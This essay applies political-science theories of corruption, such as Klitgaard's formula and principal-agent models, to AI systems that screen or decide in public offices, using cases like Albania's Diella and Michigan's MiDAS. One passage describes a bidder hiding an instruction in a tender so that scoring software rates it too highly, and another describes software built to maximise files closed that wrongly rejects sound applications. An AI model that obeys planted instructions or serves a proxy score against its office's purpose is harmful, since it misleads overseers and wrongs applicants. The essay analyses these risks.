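# Political Science Theories of Corruption Applied to AI Systems in Institutional Roles

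## What counts as corruption, and when does an AI system hold institutional power?

Corruption is the misuse of a position of trust for ends outside its purpose. Economists, political scientists, lawyers and philosophers have long studied it as something people do, such as when an inspector takes cash, a minister hires a cousin or a treasurer steals funds. Governments and firms now give artificial intelligence (AI) systems some of the work that officials and purchasing staff used to do, such as checking benefit claims or looking for rigged tenders. These systems appeal partly because they seem honest, since software has no relatives to hire and no bank account. In 2025 Albania appointed an AI system as a minister to tackle corruption. To judge whether this appeal is justified, we need to know what corruption is and how much power these systems have.

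### Defining corruption

Corruption is usually defined as "the abuse of public office for private gain", the wording the World Bank adopted in *Helping Countries Combat Corruption* (1997). An office in this sense is a role with delegated authority over other people's resources or entitlements, and the holder must use that authority for stated purposes. The Bank's definition covers officials who take bribes, favour relatives, steal state property or divert revenue. The Bank left private firms aside because it lends mainly to governments, but it acknowledged that company employees also take bribes from suppliers.

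The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* gives counterexamples to both parts of the definition of corruption as the abuse of public office for private gain. A gambler who pays a boxer to lose a fight corrupts the sport, though neither man holds public office. Police who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice corrupt their office without any private gain. Corruption also need not be illegal, since American companies could lawfully offer bribes to win foreign contracts before 1977.

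Transparency International's *What is corruption?* defines corruption as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". This covers a company's buyer as well as a customs officer, but it requires private gain. Robert Klitgaard's *International Cooperation Against Corruption* (1998) dropped both "private" and "gain", calling corruption "the misuse of office for unofficial ends". But a 2000 book he wrote with two co-authors uses the narrower "misuse of office for personal gain", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Corruption*.

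The broad definition includes some acts that few people would call corrupt, such as a clerk waiving a late fee out of pity, which serves an unofficial end. It is still the more useful definition for software. A program has no private life and so cannot gain privately, which means the narrow definition would rule out corruption whatever the program did.

### Bribery, embezzlement, favouritism and capture

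When Ronald MacLean-Abaroa became mayor of La Paz, Bolivia, in 1985, he found several kinds of corruption in city hall. Klitgaard, MacLean-Abaroa and Parris recount in *Corrupt Cities* that hyperinflation had made the old property valuations useless, and many officials were ready to visit owners and "negotiate" a figure far below the true one. The owner would save tax, the official would pocket a payment, and the city would lose revenue. This was bribery, in which an outsider pays for a decision. There was also embezzlement, with insiders selling the city's fuel, tyres and fuel injectors on the black market and fitting broken parts to its machines. Embezzlement involves no outsider seeking a decision, because insiders take what is already in their charge.

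An official who gives a job to a nephew shows favouritism. According to the encyclopedia, this differs from bribery because the nephew need not return the favour, whereas anyone who accepts a bribe owes the briber something.

Capture is a slower kind of corruption, in which a decision-maker gradually comes to serve an interested party's ends, with or without a bribe. An example from the encyclopedia illustrates this: a hamburger shop feeds police officers for free. A single hamburger usually corrupts nobody, but a long series of them may lead the police to give the shop round-the-clock protection that other businesses lack. If the owner intended that result, the gifts have corrupted the police, perhaps without any officer agreeing to a deal. Capture is hard to prosecute because there may be no such agreement. It is also the kind of corruption that most resembles what outsiders might do to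 an AI system.

### Principal, agent and client

Scholars often analyse such cases using three roles. For an office that issues building permits, the principal is the city council, which wants safe buildings and prompt approvals and delegates the authority to issue permits. The agent is the permit officer, who exercises that authority. The client is the builder who applies for a permit.

The council can see little of what the officer does. *A principal-agent model of corruption* (Groenendijk, 1997) describes a principal and an agent whose interests differ. The agent knows more than the principal, and the agent's conduct affects the outcome but does not fully determine it. A house may burn down after an honest inspection or stand for fifty years without one, so the council cannot infer the officer's conduct from the results, and checking every file costs money. Groenendijk traced the officer's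 discretion (the room to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open) to this gap in knowledge rather than to the act of delegation. A car owner has the same problem with a mechanic, even though there is no hierarchy between them.

Now suppose the builder offers the officer money. In Klitgaard's model the builder remains a client. Groenendijk treated him as a second principal, because he too wants something from the officer and pays for it, so the officer has two principals who want opposing things. The World Bank listed faster construction permits among the things that bribes buy. Officials who can shorten a delay can charge for doing so, and *An Anatomy of Corruption* points out that officials who regard their authority as a service to sell feel free to make dealings with their organisation harder.

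Groenendijk gave the principal three responses: the council can change the officer's rewards and penalties, persuade the officer to share its aims, or issue directives that narrow the officer's choices. If software replaces the officer, the council can't reward or punish the software itself, so it depends much more on the directives and the people who write them.

### Language models and AI agents

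A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that is likely to follow it. Developers train one by running an enormous amount of writing through the program and gradually adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training makes it better at following instructions. The numbers then normally stay fixed, even as the model answers new requests. When a permit office gives the model a builder's application, the model processes it together with the office's instructions and produces an answer. Someone who wants to sway the model could therefore try to do so through the application or through training. The application affects that one answer, or a few more if the office stores it and feeds it in again, while training can affect any answer the model gives in every office that uses it.

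An AI agent is typically a language model that other software runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a web search, a database or a payment system. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments staffed by AI agents. An agent receives a description of its institution, the current state of affairs and recent events, then writes out an action. A separate program works out the consequences and updates the record, and the cycle repeats. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, describe agents used by clients of government services, which compare a person's data with eligibility rules or watch for benefits the person could claim.

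"Agent" has a different meaning in corruption theory than in AI. In corruption theory, an agent is any person or machine that exercises delegated authority, while an AI agent is software that acts through tools, whether or not anyone has given it authority over others. Many AI systems in government are statistical models that learn from past cases and give each new case a risk score, without using a language model.

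### Four degrees of authority

An AI system holds an institutional role when its outputs decide or strongly shape outcomes for other people, either in an office or in an ongoing market function such as buying or pricing. The software's sophistication matters less than what has to happen after it produces an output. In most cases, the system has one of four levels of authority, from lowest to highest: it advises, screens, decides subject to review, or decides or transacts alone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has explored 200 government uses of AI across 11 functions, so the examples here are a small sample.

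In American food aid, AI advises on decisions about benefits. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan applications to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) for possible mistakes before benefits go out. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought such technology. The software flags problems but does not set benefits, so it has little formal authority. Its flags carry more weight because of a new federal law, under which most states with payment error rates of at least 6 per cent will eventually have to cover up to 15 per cent of benefits themselves. The national error rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. States above the threshold have good reason to discourage caseworkers from approving flagged applications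 without further checks. Applicants may then wait longer or go without benefits, although most errors are unintentional and some are underpayments.

A screening system chooses which cases officials look at. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for review. The department told IBTimes UK (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*) that staff make every decision on a selected claim. This limits the system's power, but being selected is still a burden. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. That figure describes reviews in general, and a good model might improve on it.

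Screening is more advanced in procurement. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission runs a system called BRIAS, which draws on data from more than 720 public bodies and checks about 60,000 procurement cases a year for bidding patterns that suggest collusion. Investigators use the results to decide which cases to pursue. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026) reports that the resulting fines were nearly 40 times the system's maintenance costs over seven years, though those costs exclude the investigators' wages. In Brazil, a system called Alice flags suspicious tenders and automates audits, and OECD's *AI in Government* reports that it cut the average audit from 400 days to eight.

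Much of a screening system's power lies in the cases it doesn't flag. An official can correct a false alarm but may never open a file the system ranked at the bottom. A bidding ring that learned which patterns score low would gain something close to protection from investigation.

When an AI system's decisions are subject to review, they take effect unless a person intervenes. The evidence for this arrangement is weaker. According to the policy expert Yakov Yakubovich, Moscow's social treasury has used AI since 2025 to check documents for subsidies, which cut processing from two days to one hour. His account appears in Газета СПБ РУ's *Жителей России предупредили о рисках внедрения ИИ в социальную поддержку*, a Russian news item on the risks of AI in social support. The same item reports that a mother of five in St Petersburg received 15 refusals in a row because the software, after an update,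 no longer recognised her relationship to her child. If officials reviewed these refusals, the review did not help her. The item comes from a regional outlet relaying one expert, and it does not establish how much of either process a person controlled.

Human review also requires enough staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports an IT official's judgement that cuts make it untenable to keep a human in the loop at the US Agriculture Department. Meanwhile, Schmitz and colleagues note that some German social courts largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. An official who has ten seconds for a refusal, rather than ten minutes, can sign it but not review it, so the system is in effect deciding alone.

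At the top of the scale, an AI system's output takes effect without a person's approval. In a market, a purchasing system that places orders up to a set sum would hold this authority, as would pricing software that posts prices straight to a shop. The clearest example in government is a plan by the United Arab Emirates to run half of its government services on AI agents within two years, using a system that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time" without human intervention. *Beware of Government by AI*, by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, calls the plan reckless. The announcement itself gives the system no authority, and the Emirates may hand over much less than it has promised. But cruder software has already held such power. According to the same paper, Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms that assessed whether people were eligible for home care and how much they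 should get. Some severely disabled people lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care overnight, before courts ordered a halt.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru judge that deployments in which AI agents hold formal authority inside an organisation "remain limited", and nothing in these cases contradicts that. It is often hard to tell from outside whether a system holds such authority. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) lists unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits as work that American states now run through AI. A permit system that fits this description might only check applications for missing signatures, or it might deny permits itself.

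Suppose an AI system replaces the officer who issues building permits, and it turns builders away, leaving them no officer to bribe. They still want their permits, and the people who wrote the system's instructions, supplied the model, chose its training data or can switch it off may now be able to influence the decision. Klitgaard's theory helps identify the powers that the new arrangement leaves unchecked, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's helps identify the people on whom the office has come to depend. Both are relevant to whether replacing a person with a machine removes corruption or moves it elsewhere.

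## How well does Klitgaard's formula explain corruption among human officials?

A builder who needs a permit is in a weak position if only one officer can grant it, the rules leave that officer room for judgement, and nobody checks the result. Robert Klitgaard, an American scholar of economic development, expressed this idea in his 1988 book *Controlling Corruption* as the formula C = M + D − A, or corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Monopoly here means that people who need a decision cannot get it from anyone else. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In his 1998 article, Klitgaard applied the formula to public, private and non-profit bodies in rich and poor countries alike. He claimed only that corruption tends to occur where a person or organisation has both monopoly and discretion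 and answers to nobody.

### The official's calculation

The formula is based on Klitgaard's view that corruption is "a crime of calculation, not passion". He accepted that some officials resist every temptation and others resist most, but he expected many to give in when bribes are large, detection is unlikely and penalties are light.

Written as an inequality, the same reasoning is that an official takes a bribe when b > m + pF. Here b is the size of the bribe, m is its moral cost (the sum that would just make up for the official's guilt or shame), p is the chance of detection, and F is the penalty in money, including any salary lost through dismissal. Multiplying p by F gives the average loss, so a one-in-twenty chance of losing 100,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 5,000. This is a simplification, since a cautious official would want more than 5,000 to run that risk.

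Suppose a permit officer could get 10,000 for approving a builder's plans. His moral cost, the value he places on a clear conscience, is 2,000, the chance of detection is 5 per cent, and the penalty is 100,000. He accepts because the bribe exceeds his threshold of 2,000 + 0.05 × 100,000 = 7,000. Doubling either the chance of detection or the penalty would raise the threshold to 12,000, and he would refuse. With the penalty unchanged, he changes his mind at a detection rate of 8 per cent, so an audit programme that raised the rate from 5 to 7 per cent would cost money without changing his conduct. A colleague with a moral cost of 6,000 would refuse even at 5 per cent, because her threshold is 11,000, so honest and dishonest officers can work under the same rules.

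Monopoly and discretion affect the size of the bribe. The builder will pay up to 10,000 if the permit is worth that much to him and only this officer can grant it. Suppose an honest officer across town can also grant it, after a delay that would cost the builder 3,000. He then won't pay the first officer more than 3,000, well below the officer's threshold of 7,000. If the officer has no discretion and must approve any plans that meet a published standard, a builder whose plans comply has little reason to pay, though one with unsafe plans still has reason to bribe the officer to break the rules.

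Accountability affects both p and F, and the inequality multiplies them, so if auditors detect every bribe but can't get anyone punished, pF is still zero. In *Addressing corruption together*, a paper for the OECD, Klitgaard (2015) reported the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's view that enforcement matters even more than accountability. That view is consistent with the formula if accountability includes the power to impose consequences.

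The moral cost is the hardest quantity to measure, and it varies between people and between societies. In *On Culture and Corruption*, Klitgaard (2017) noted that measures of corruption correlate strongly with cultural variables such as the strength of family ties. He concluded that the decision to be corrupt involves a calculation of risks and rewards but also cultural norms, for which C = M + D − A has no term.

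### A checklist rather than an equation

Nobody can calculate a result from Klitgaard's formula, because monopoly, discretion and accountability have no common unit. Adding monopoly to discretion also gives odd results. If a clerk has the only stamp but must stamp every form that reaches his desk, he has no decision to sell, yet the formula still counts his monopoly towards corruption.

The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson criticised the formula in *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* (2014) on the Global Anticorruption Blog. A commenter there found another fault in the arithmetic: monopoly, discretion and accountability partly measure the same thing. An official who shares power with someone else has less discretion, so monopoly is arguably a part of discretion. More accountability usually means less discretion too.

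Klitgaard seems never to have meant the formula as arithmetic. In 2015 he wrote that corruption follows it "metaphorically". In 1998 he recommended it for "vulnerability assessments", in which reformers look for places in an institution where corruption could take hold. In another comment under Stephenson's post, the commenter, evidently Klitgaard himself, explained that the formula had appeared in a text box in the 1988 book, in the middle of a longer analysis of principals, agents and clients and a checklist for policymakers. The commenter considered the formula valuable because it changes how people see the problem. People who blame corruption on culture or immorality often conclude that nothing can be done, and the formula directs their attention to arrangements that a government can change.

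Klitgaard gave an example from the Philippines. Weeks after Benigno Aquino III became president in 2010, his cabinet spent a day studying data on corruption, another country's success and some abstract models, and by evening it had the outline of a national strategy. The Philippines then rose from 133rd on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index in 2010 to 94th in 2013. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the formula. The index measures perceptions, Aquino's government also prosecuted senior figures and changed how it drew up budgets, and in 2014 Aquino himself was accused of abusing his power. The episode shows that ministers found the models useful, but it doesn't show that the models are right.

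### Field evidence on the three terms

The best evidence concerns accountability. Benjamin Olken's 2007 study *Monitoring Corruption* reports a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government normally audited about 4 per cent of such projects, but officials in randomly chosen villages learned in advance that theirs would certainly be audited. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had cost, and Olken measured missing spending by comparing those estimates with the official accounts. The certain audits cut missing spending by eight percentage points, from just over a quarter of the total. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average.

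This result fits the inequality well, since Olken changed the chance of detection and little else. It also shows that much corruption can remain after a large change in one term. Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain, perhaps because an audit did not guarantee punishment. Olken also found that project officials in the audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives. Some of the corruption apparently shifted from theft, which auditors could find, to favouritism, which they were less likely to penalise.

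Governments can also raise the penalty for corruption without changing the criminal law, by paying officials more so that they lose more if they are dismissed. Georgia cut the number of its police sharply in the 2000s and raised the salaries of those who remained. The country climbed from the 6th percentile of the Corruption Perceptions Index in 2003 to the 68th in 2008, according to Klitgaard, although corruption persisted in its courts. But Georgia also prosecuted senior officials and business leaders, rewrote its anti-corruption laws and brought in ministers from outside the political class, so nobody can say how much the higher salaries contributed.

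The evidence on discretion is mixed. Italian public bodies must award public works contracts above a certain value by open auction, but below it they can more easily choose which firms to invite. Decio Coviello, Andrea Guglielmo and Giancarlo Spagnolo compared contracts just above and just below that threshold in their 2018 paper *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*. These contracts should otherwise be much alike, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the added discretion. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, as Klitgaard would expect if buyers were favouring their friends. But the results of the contracts were no worse, and may have been better, so buyers may have chosen the same firm again either corruptly or because they had learned that it finishes on time.

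Italian public bodies paid very different prices for equivalent standard goods. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti estimated how much of the overpayment was active waste, which benefits the buyer, as a bribe does, and how much was passive waste, which benefits nobody in the office. To distinguish the two, they used the ready-negotiated deals that a national purchasing agency sometimes offered. A buyer who overpays out of clumsiness gains by taking such a deal, but one who takes a cut of inflated prices has reason to avoid it. They estimated that 83 per cent of the waste was passive. Central government bodies had less freedom than semi-autonomous agencies but paid at least 22 per cent more.

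That estimate depends on the economists' reading of why buyers accept or avoid the agency's deals, and it covers only standard goods, where overcharging is easier to spot than on a bridge. Still, it is a serious warning to anyone who uses the formula to design an office, because rules that take away discretion in order to stop bribery may add to the larger problem of bad buying.

Klitgaard relied on case histories for his evidence on monopoly. Ronald MacLean-Abaroa, the mayor of La Paz, took the city out of the construction business so that private companies could compete for its public works. Argentina published the prices its hospitals paid for supplies, which quickly exposed inflated deals. Klitgaard chose these cases because they had succeeded, and MacLean-Abaroa was changing many other things in La Paz at the same time. The Argentine case also fits accountability better than monopoly,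 because publishing prices made inflated ones easier to notice but did not by itself create new suppliers.

Reviews of whole programmes are less encouraging. *Grappling with the “real politics” of systemic corruption* (Marquette and Peiffer, 2018) cites a 2012 survey of the evidence that found only reforms of public financial management (how a government budgets, spends and accounts for money) clearly reduced corruption. The evidence for oversight institutions, support for civil society and similar reforms was fair at best. Klitgaard himself described the statistical literature as agnostic. Researchers have few countries to compare, poor data and no agreement on which model to use, so he doubted that a government could learn from their results which reform would work in its own circumstances.

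### When competition and control backfire

Stephenson objected on the Global Anticorruption Blog that a formula implies a general law, even though reducing monopoly, reducing discretion or increasing accountability can each make corruption worse. He did not dispute that unaccountable officials with sole power over important decisions are sometimes corrupt.

Competition between officials lets a dishonest firm shop around for a corrupt official. Our builder with unsafe plans would welcome a second permit office if its inspector were easier to bribe. Whole jurisdictions can also compete by offering the most attractive opportunities for corruption.

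Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had worked out part of this problem in their 1993 paper *Corruption*. If several officials can each issue the same permit, they undercut one another and the bribe falls. But when a client needs several different permits, such as a builder who needs approvals for fire safety, water and construction, each official has a monopoly over one of them, and dividing the power raises the total bribe.

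Suppose, for example, that 12 builders want to build, and one of them gives up for every 1,000 added to the total bribe. A single official who controls all the approvals earns most by charging 6,000, which leaves six builders and brings in 36,000. If two officials split the approvals and set their bribes separately, each ignores the income the other loses when he raises his own bribe, and each ends up charging 4,000. The total rises to 8,000, only four builders go ahead, and the officials together collect 32,000, so both the builders and the officials are worse off. With three officials, the total reaches 9,000.

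Shleifer and Vishny also distinguished bribery with theft from bribery without it. An official who must hand the legal fee to the treasury can only add a bribe on top, so an honest competitor will take his customers. But an official who keeps the fee can charge less than the legal price and still profit. His customers save money, so they have no reason to report him, and competition then helps spread corruption.

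These arguments count less against Klitgaard's definition of monopoly than against the advice people draw from it. Three officials who each control a necessary approval have three monopolies, and Klitgaard would presumably agree that this is worse than one. The bad advice is to divide power without checking whether the client can go elsewhere. The builder with unsafe plans is a harder case, because his second office does reduce monopoly but harms the building's future occupants, who have no part in the bargain.

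Stephenson objects that tighter limits on discretion reduce officials' abuse of the choices the law allows them, but may lead more officials to break the limits. This is particularly likely if the rules seem foolish and people see no shame in ignoring them. In the inequality, a foolish rule lowers m, the moral cost of taking money to break it. Tight rules also stop honest officials from adapting to unusual cases, and they may deter capable people from government work.

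Stephenson thought the formula's claim about accountability was either true by definition or doubtful. It is true by definition if "accountable" just means that officials don't abuse their power. If the word means closer control by superiors or voters, the effect on corruption depends on who is in control and what they want. A corrupt minister who gains more power over honest clerks can make them collect bribes for him. Politicians under pressure for quick results may take illicit campaign money to pay for them.

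He also described "hyper-accountability", in which officials expect to lose their jobs as soon as anything goes wrong, whether or not they are to blame. The inequality helps explain why this might backfire. Suppose 60,000 of our permit officer's 100,000 penalty is future salary. If he expects to lose the job soon anyway, a conviction would cost him only the other 40,000. Even with a 10 per cent chance of detection, his threshold is then 2,000 + 0.10 × 40,000 = 6,000, so he takes the 10,000 bribe.

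After the reply about the text box, Stephenson kept his criticisms of the formula but praised the analysis around it in the 1988 book. He said he had been reacting at least as much to people who repeat the formula without that analysis. The formula seems good at identifying offices where corruption could occur, but to choose a remedy, a reformer also has to know who the clients are, what they are buying and who supervises the supervisors.

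### What if everyone is corrupt?

In a 2013 paper that Marquette and Peiffer discuss, Persson, Rothstein and Teorell raised the more radical objection that the principal-agent model on which Klitgaard built mischaracterizes systemic corruption, which is corruption so common that people regard it as normal. A reform that helps principals monitor their agents works only if the principals want to monitor them. In a thoroughly corrupt state, the minister may be taking a share of the bribes and the voters may expect nothing better. The three scholars therefore treat corruption as a collective action problem, in which people would be better off if everyone behaved honestly but each gains little by being honest alone.

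The officer in the permit office may refuse a bribe among honest colleagues and accept the same bribe among corrupt ones. Among honest colleagues, he has a 10 per cent chance of detection and a moral cost of 2,000, so he refuses the 10,000. In an office where everyone takes bribes, nobody will report him and few will think worse of him. If his chance of detection falls to 2 per cent and his moral cost to 500, his threshold drops to 2,500 and he accepts, although the bribe and the penalty haven't changed. To restore honesty through the penalty alone, a minister would have to raise it from 100,000 to at least 475,000 and would need courts willing to impose it.

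The example also shows that the two theories are compatible, because the same inequality produces both the honest office and the corrupt one. Klitgaard had allowed for this in 1998, when he described business people locked in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly although all would gain from cooperating. The result was a "corrupt equilibrium" that benefited rulers, top civil servants and some companies but harmed society. He later extended the dilemma to many people at once.

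The permit office differs from a prisoners' dilemma, though, in a way that affects what reformers should do. In a prisoners' dilemma, a firm gains by bribing even if every rival is honest, so corruption returns unless the rewards change permanently. Our officer would stay honest if his colleagues were honest, so a shock that convinced everyone that the others had stopped might be enough to keep him honest. Collective-action scholars emphasize expectations about what other people do, and that emphasis fits the permit office better than it fits a prisoners' dilemma.

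Marquette and Peiffer defended the principal-agent model on several grounds. Principals in the model act on their interests rather than on moral principles, so a minister who profits from bribery and declines to stop it fits the theory. Scholars also commonly describe two layers, with bureaucrats as agents of politicians and politicians as agents of the public. And both principal-agent and collective action theory assume that people weigh the gains from corruption against the risk of having to answer for it. Marquette and Peiffer added that the critics had used only a small part of collective action theory, concentrating on trust when other researchers had found that group size, monitoring and long time horizons can matter too.

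In 2021 Stephenson took up the same argument on the Global Anticorruption Blog, in reply to an essay by Bo Rothstein. Rothstein had written that if the principal-agent theory were correct, ending corruption should have been easy, since everyone knows how to design incentives. Stephenson answered that economists study principal-agent problems because the principal's lack of knowledge makes them hard to solve. He also applied Rothstein's argument to Rothstein's own proposal that governments win trust by providing security, infrastructure and education. If the leaders of a corrupt country care only about enriching themselves, Stephenson argued, they have no more reason to build good schools than to hire honest auditors.

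This reply counters the claim that principal-agent theory is wrong, but it doesn't resolve the critics' practical complaint. Klitgaard's formula includes accountability without explaining where it comes from. Olken's audits worked in a corrupt environment because someone above the villages was willing to carry them out. Mungiu-Pippidi (2018), in *Seven Steps to Control of Corruption*, tested the usual anti-corruption tools and similarly concluded that the few that work do so only where people inside the country are able and willing to use them.

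Marquette and Peiffer also thought that both theories were incomplete because they treat corruption only as a problem. Corruption persists partly because it solves problems for the people involved. Klitgaard observed that in many countries a typical official's salary cannot support a family. In those countries, bribes may keep the office staffed, and an audit campaign that stopped them could leave the builder with no one to issue his permit.

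Stephenson agreed with Rothstein that the main obstacles to reform are often political. Researchers have documented the harms of corruption in great detail and tested a growing number of remedies, but they know much less about what persuades people in power to adopt them. Stephenson thought that leaders in Ukraine, Brazil, Indonesia and several other countries had at times been open to real reform, so corrupt systems can sometimes produce a willing principal.

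## Can an AI system be corrupt if it seeks nothing for itself?

Klitgaard's official takes a bribe because he wants the money, and many people conclude that nobody can corrupt software because it has no such motive. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, relied on this idea in September 2025 when he made an AI system called Diella a minister and put it in charge of overseeing public procurement. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (DW) and said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). The reason given in Diella's address to parliament was that the system had "no personal ambition or interests" (Fortune, 2025).

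The argument is that a machine cannot be corrupt because corruption requires private gain, and a machine has no private interests and so cannot gain anything. If so, an office run by a machine is clean.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premises are true. A cash register has no use for money either, but shops that have one still lose money to dishonest cashiers and customers. To show that an office is free of corruption, Rama would also have to show that nobody can use the AI system for their own ends.

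### Testing the premises

The first premise, that corruption requires private gain, is doubtful even for human officials, since police who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice seem corrupt too. The usual definitions are also vague about whose gain counts. "The abuse of entrusted power for private gain" could mean gain for the person who abuses the power or for anyone, such as a nephew who gets a job.

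The second premise is more plausible, but it supports only part of Rama's promise. Bribes and threats work through what people want or fear, so they don't work on software that wants and fears nothing. Favouritism, however, can arise without these motives. If procurement software gives bidders points for every public contract they have completed, it will favour established firms over better newcomers, even though it has no stake in who wins.

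Having no interests protects software from temptation, but it also makes software impossible to deter. In Klitgaard's calculation, the bribe is worth nothing to it, and the moral cost and the penalty are also zero. An outsider who finds a way to change its output faces only the defences its designers built in, whereas an honest officer might become suspicious and call the police.

An AI system without interests can still have an aim, in the sense that its designers built it to raise some score or carry out some instruction. That aim may differ from the purpose of the office it holds.

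### When an office-holder uses the system

Corruption can enter an office run by AI most simply through the people in charge of the system. In a working paper for Transparency International, Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill (2022) introduced the term "corrupt AI" for the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain. Power holders can do this by designing a system for a corrupt purpose, manipulating an existing one, or using a sound one corruptly.

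Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* gives examples of how people in power could use AI corruptly. A politician might commission realistic fake videos of an opponent, or an official might alter a procurement system's code so that contracts go to his friends. It also describes China's Zero Trust project, which looks for corruption among more than 60 million public officials by comparing 150 databases, including bank statements and property transfers. Whoever controls such a system could use it against rivals by choosing which flags to pursue, and this would be corrupt even if every flag were accurate.

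All of these fit the narrowest definition of corruption, because a person abuses entrusted power and gains from it. The machine's lack of interests doesn't change that, and using a machine may even make the abuse easier. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, warned that people who act through AI partners or delegates may "reap unethical benefits while feeling good about themselves". *Bribes for bias* adds that complex software makes manipulation harder to detect, and that an office with fewer staff has fewer potential whistleblowers.

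The permit officer in Klitgaard's model refused any bribe below 7,000. Suppose that acting through software halves both his moral cost, to 1,000, and his chance of detection, to 2.5 per cent. With the same penalty of 100,000, his threshold falls to 1,000 + 0.025 × 100,000 = 3,500, so he would now accept a bribe of 5,000. The halving is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the true effect in a real office. Bribes may also be larger, because a program altered to favour a firm does so in every case it handles, which is worth far more to the firm than a single permit.

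### When an outsider bends the system

In a second kind of case, nobody inside the office does anything dishonest. A bidder words a tender so that the software scores it too highly, perhaps by hiding an instruction in the document, and wins the contract. The bidder gains, the software exercises the authority, and the officials who sign the contract believe that the best firm won.

Transparency International's definitions don't clearly cover this. The 2022 version requires a public power holder to commit the abuse. The later version, in *Addressing corrupt uses of artificial intelligence*, requires an intentional abuse that benefits "entrusted powerholders", and the bidder holds no entrusted power. *Bribes for bias* is broader and includes people who exploit weaknesses in otherwise useful systems. Its example is a doctor who changes a few pixels in a picture of a harmless mole so that image-recognition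 software labels it cancerous and he can prescribe expensive treatment.

The doctor is a borderline case. In relation to his patient, he is an office-holder who abuses his position by betraying the patient's trust. But if an insurer uses the same software to decide which treatments to pay for, he is an outsider who has deceived the insurer as a client might.

Tricking an office once seems to be fraud rather than corruption. When a builder shows forged safety certificates to an honest permit officer, we blame the builder and feel sorry for the officer, and nobody calls the permit office corrupt. That description seems less right if the outsider changes how the system treats every later application. The office then serves his ends day after day, which is capture, as with the police and the hamburger shop. Klitgaard's "unofficial ends" fits such a case more easily than "private gain", which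 fits only if an outsider's gain counts.

### When the score replaces the purpose

Michigan's unemployment agency used to interview claimants before deciding whether they had committed fraud. It then hired three companies to build MiDAS, a system that detected and judged fraud automatically. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS wrongly flagged more than 34,000 people, and investigations found that about 90 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. One cause of the errors was that MiDAS treated any mismatch between a claimant's information and other government or employer records as fraud, even if it was an honest mistake.

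No outsider had to improperly influence MiDAS for this to happen, and no official had to profit from it. The same could happen in a permit office if the council had its software built to close as many files a day as possible. A refusal closes a file just as an approval does, and refusing a complicated application may be quicker than checking it. The software could then reject builders with good plans and still score well on the number of files closed.

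Such cases do not fit "private gain." Transparency International's working paper explicitly excludes them by separating corrupt use of AI from the unintended consequences of adopting it. *Bribes for bias* says that most documented harms from AI are unintentional side effects, so this exclusion is large. The cases fit "unofficial ends" only if closing files or matching records counts as an end, even though nobody wants it for its own sake.

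### Disloyalty, taint and the duties of office

The word "corruption" covers two ideas that scholars often confuse, disloyalty and taint. An official is disloyal when he treats the authority his principal gave him as his own and uses it in a deal with someone else. A permit officer who approves unsafe plans in return for a donation to a children's hospital is disloyal even though he gains nothing, because he has traded away a power that belonged to the council. A person is tainted when an outside influence warps their character or judgement, as heroin does to an addict. This can happen through no fault of their own, and an otherwise excellent officer can take a single bribe without being tainted. We punish disloyalty because the person chose it, and we treat taint by removing the influence.

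An official who rewrites procurement software to favour his friends is disloyal, and the software is his tool. Software that an outsider has tampered with is a good example of corruption as taint. It made no deal and betrayed nobody, but its decisions are no longer sound. So it can be reasonable to call the software corrupt, even though it would make no sense to blame it.

MiDAS does not fit well with the idea of corruption as a deal, because it made none. It also does not fit well with the idea of corruption as taint, which implies an earlier healthy state that can be restored. No outside influence had spoiled MiDAS, and it never had a healthy state because it was built around the wrong score.

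In *Upholding public institutions in the midst of conflicts*, the philosophers Ceva and Ferretti (2021) define corruption without mentioning gain. Each office has a mandate, which sets out its rights and duties in keeping with the institution's purpose. Officials depend on one another to do their work, so they owe one another an account of how they use their powers. Corruption is a failure of this "office accountability" in which officials use their powers for an agenda whose rationale they can't justify under their mandate.

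Under this definition, reasons matter as well as results. Suppose our permit officer approves a builder's plans because the builder owes him money and can repay it once the house is sold. The plans are sound, but the officer could not give his colleagues his real reason. The approval is corrupt by this definition, though an auditor who checked only whether the plans met the standard would find nothing wrong.

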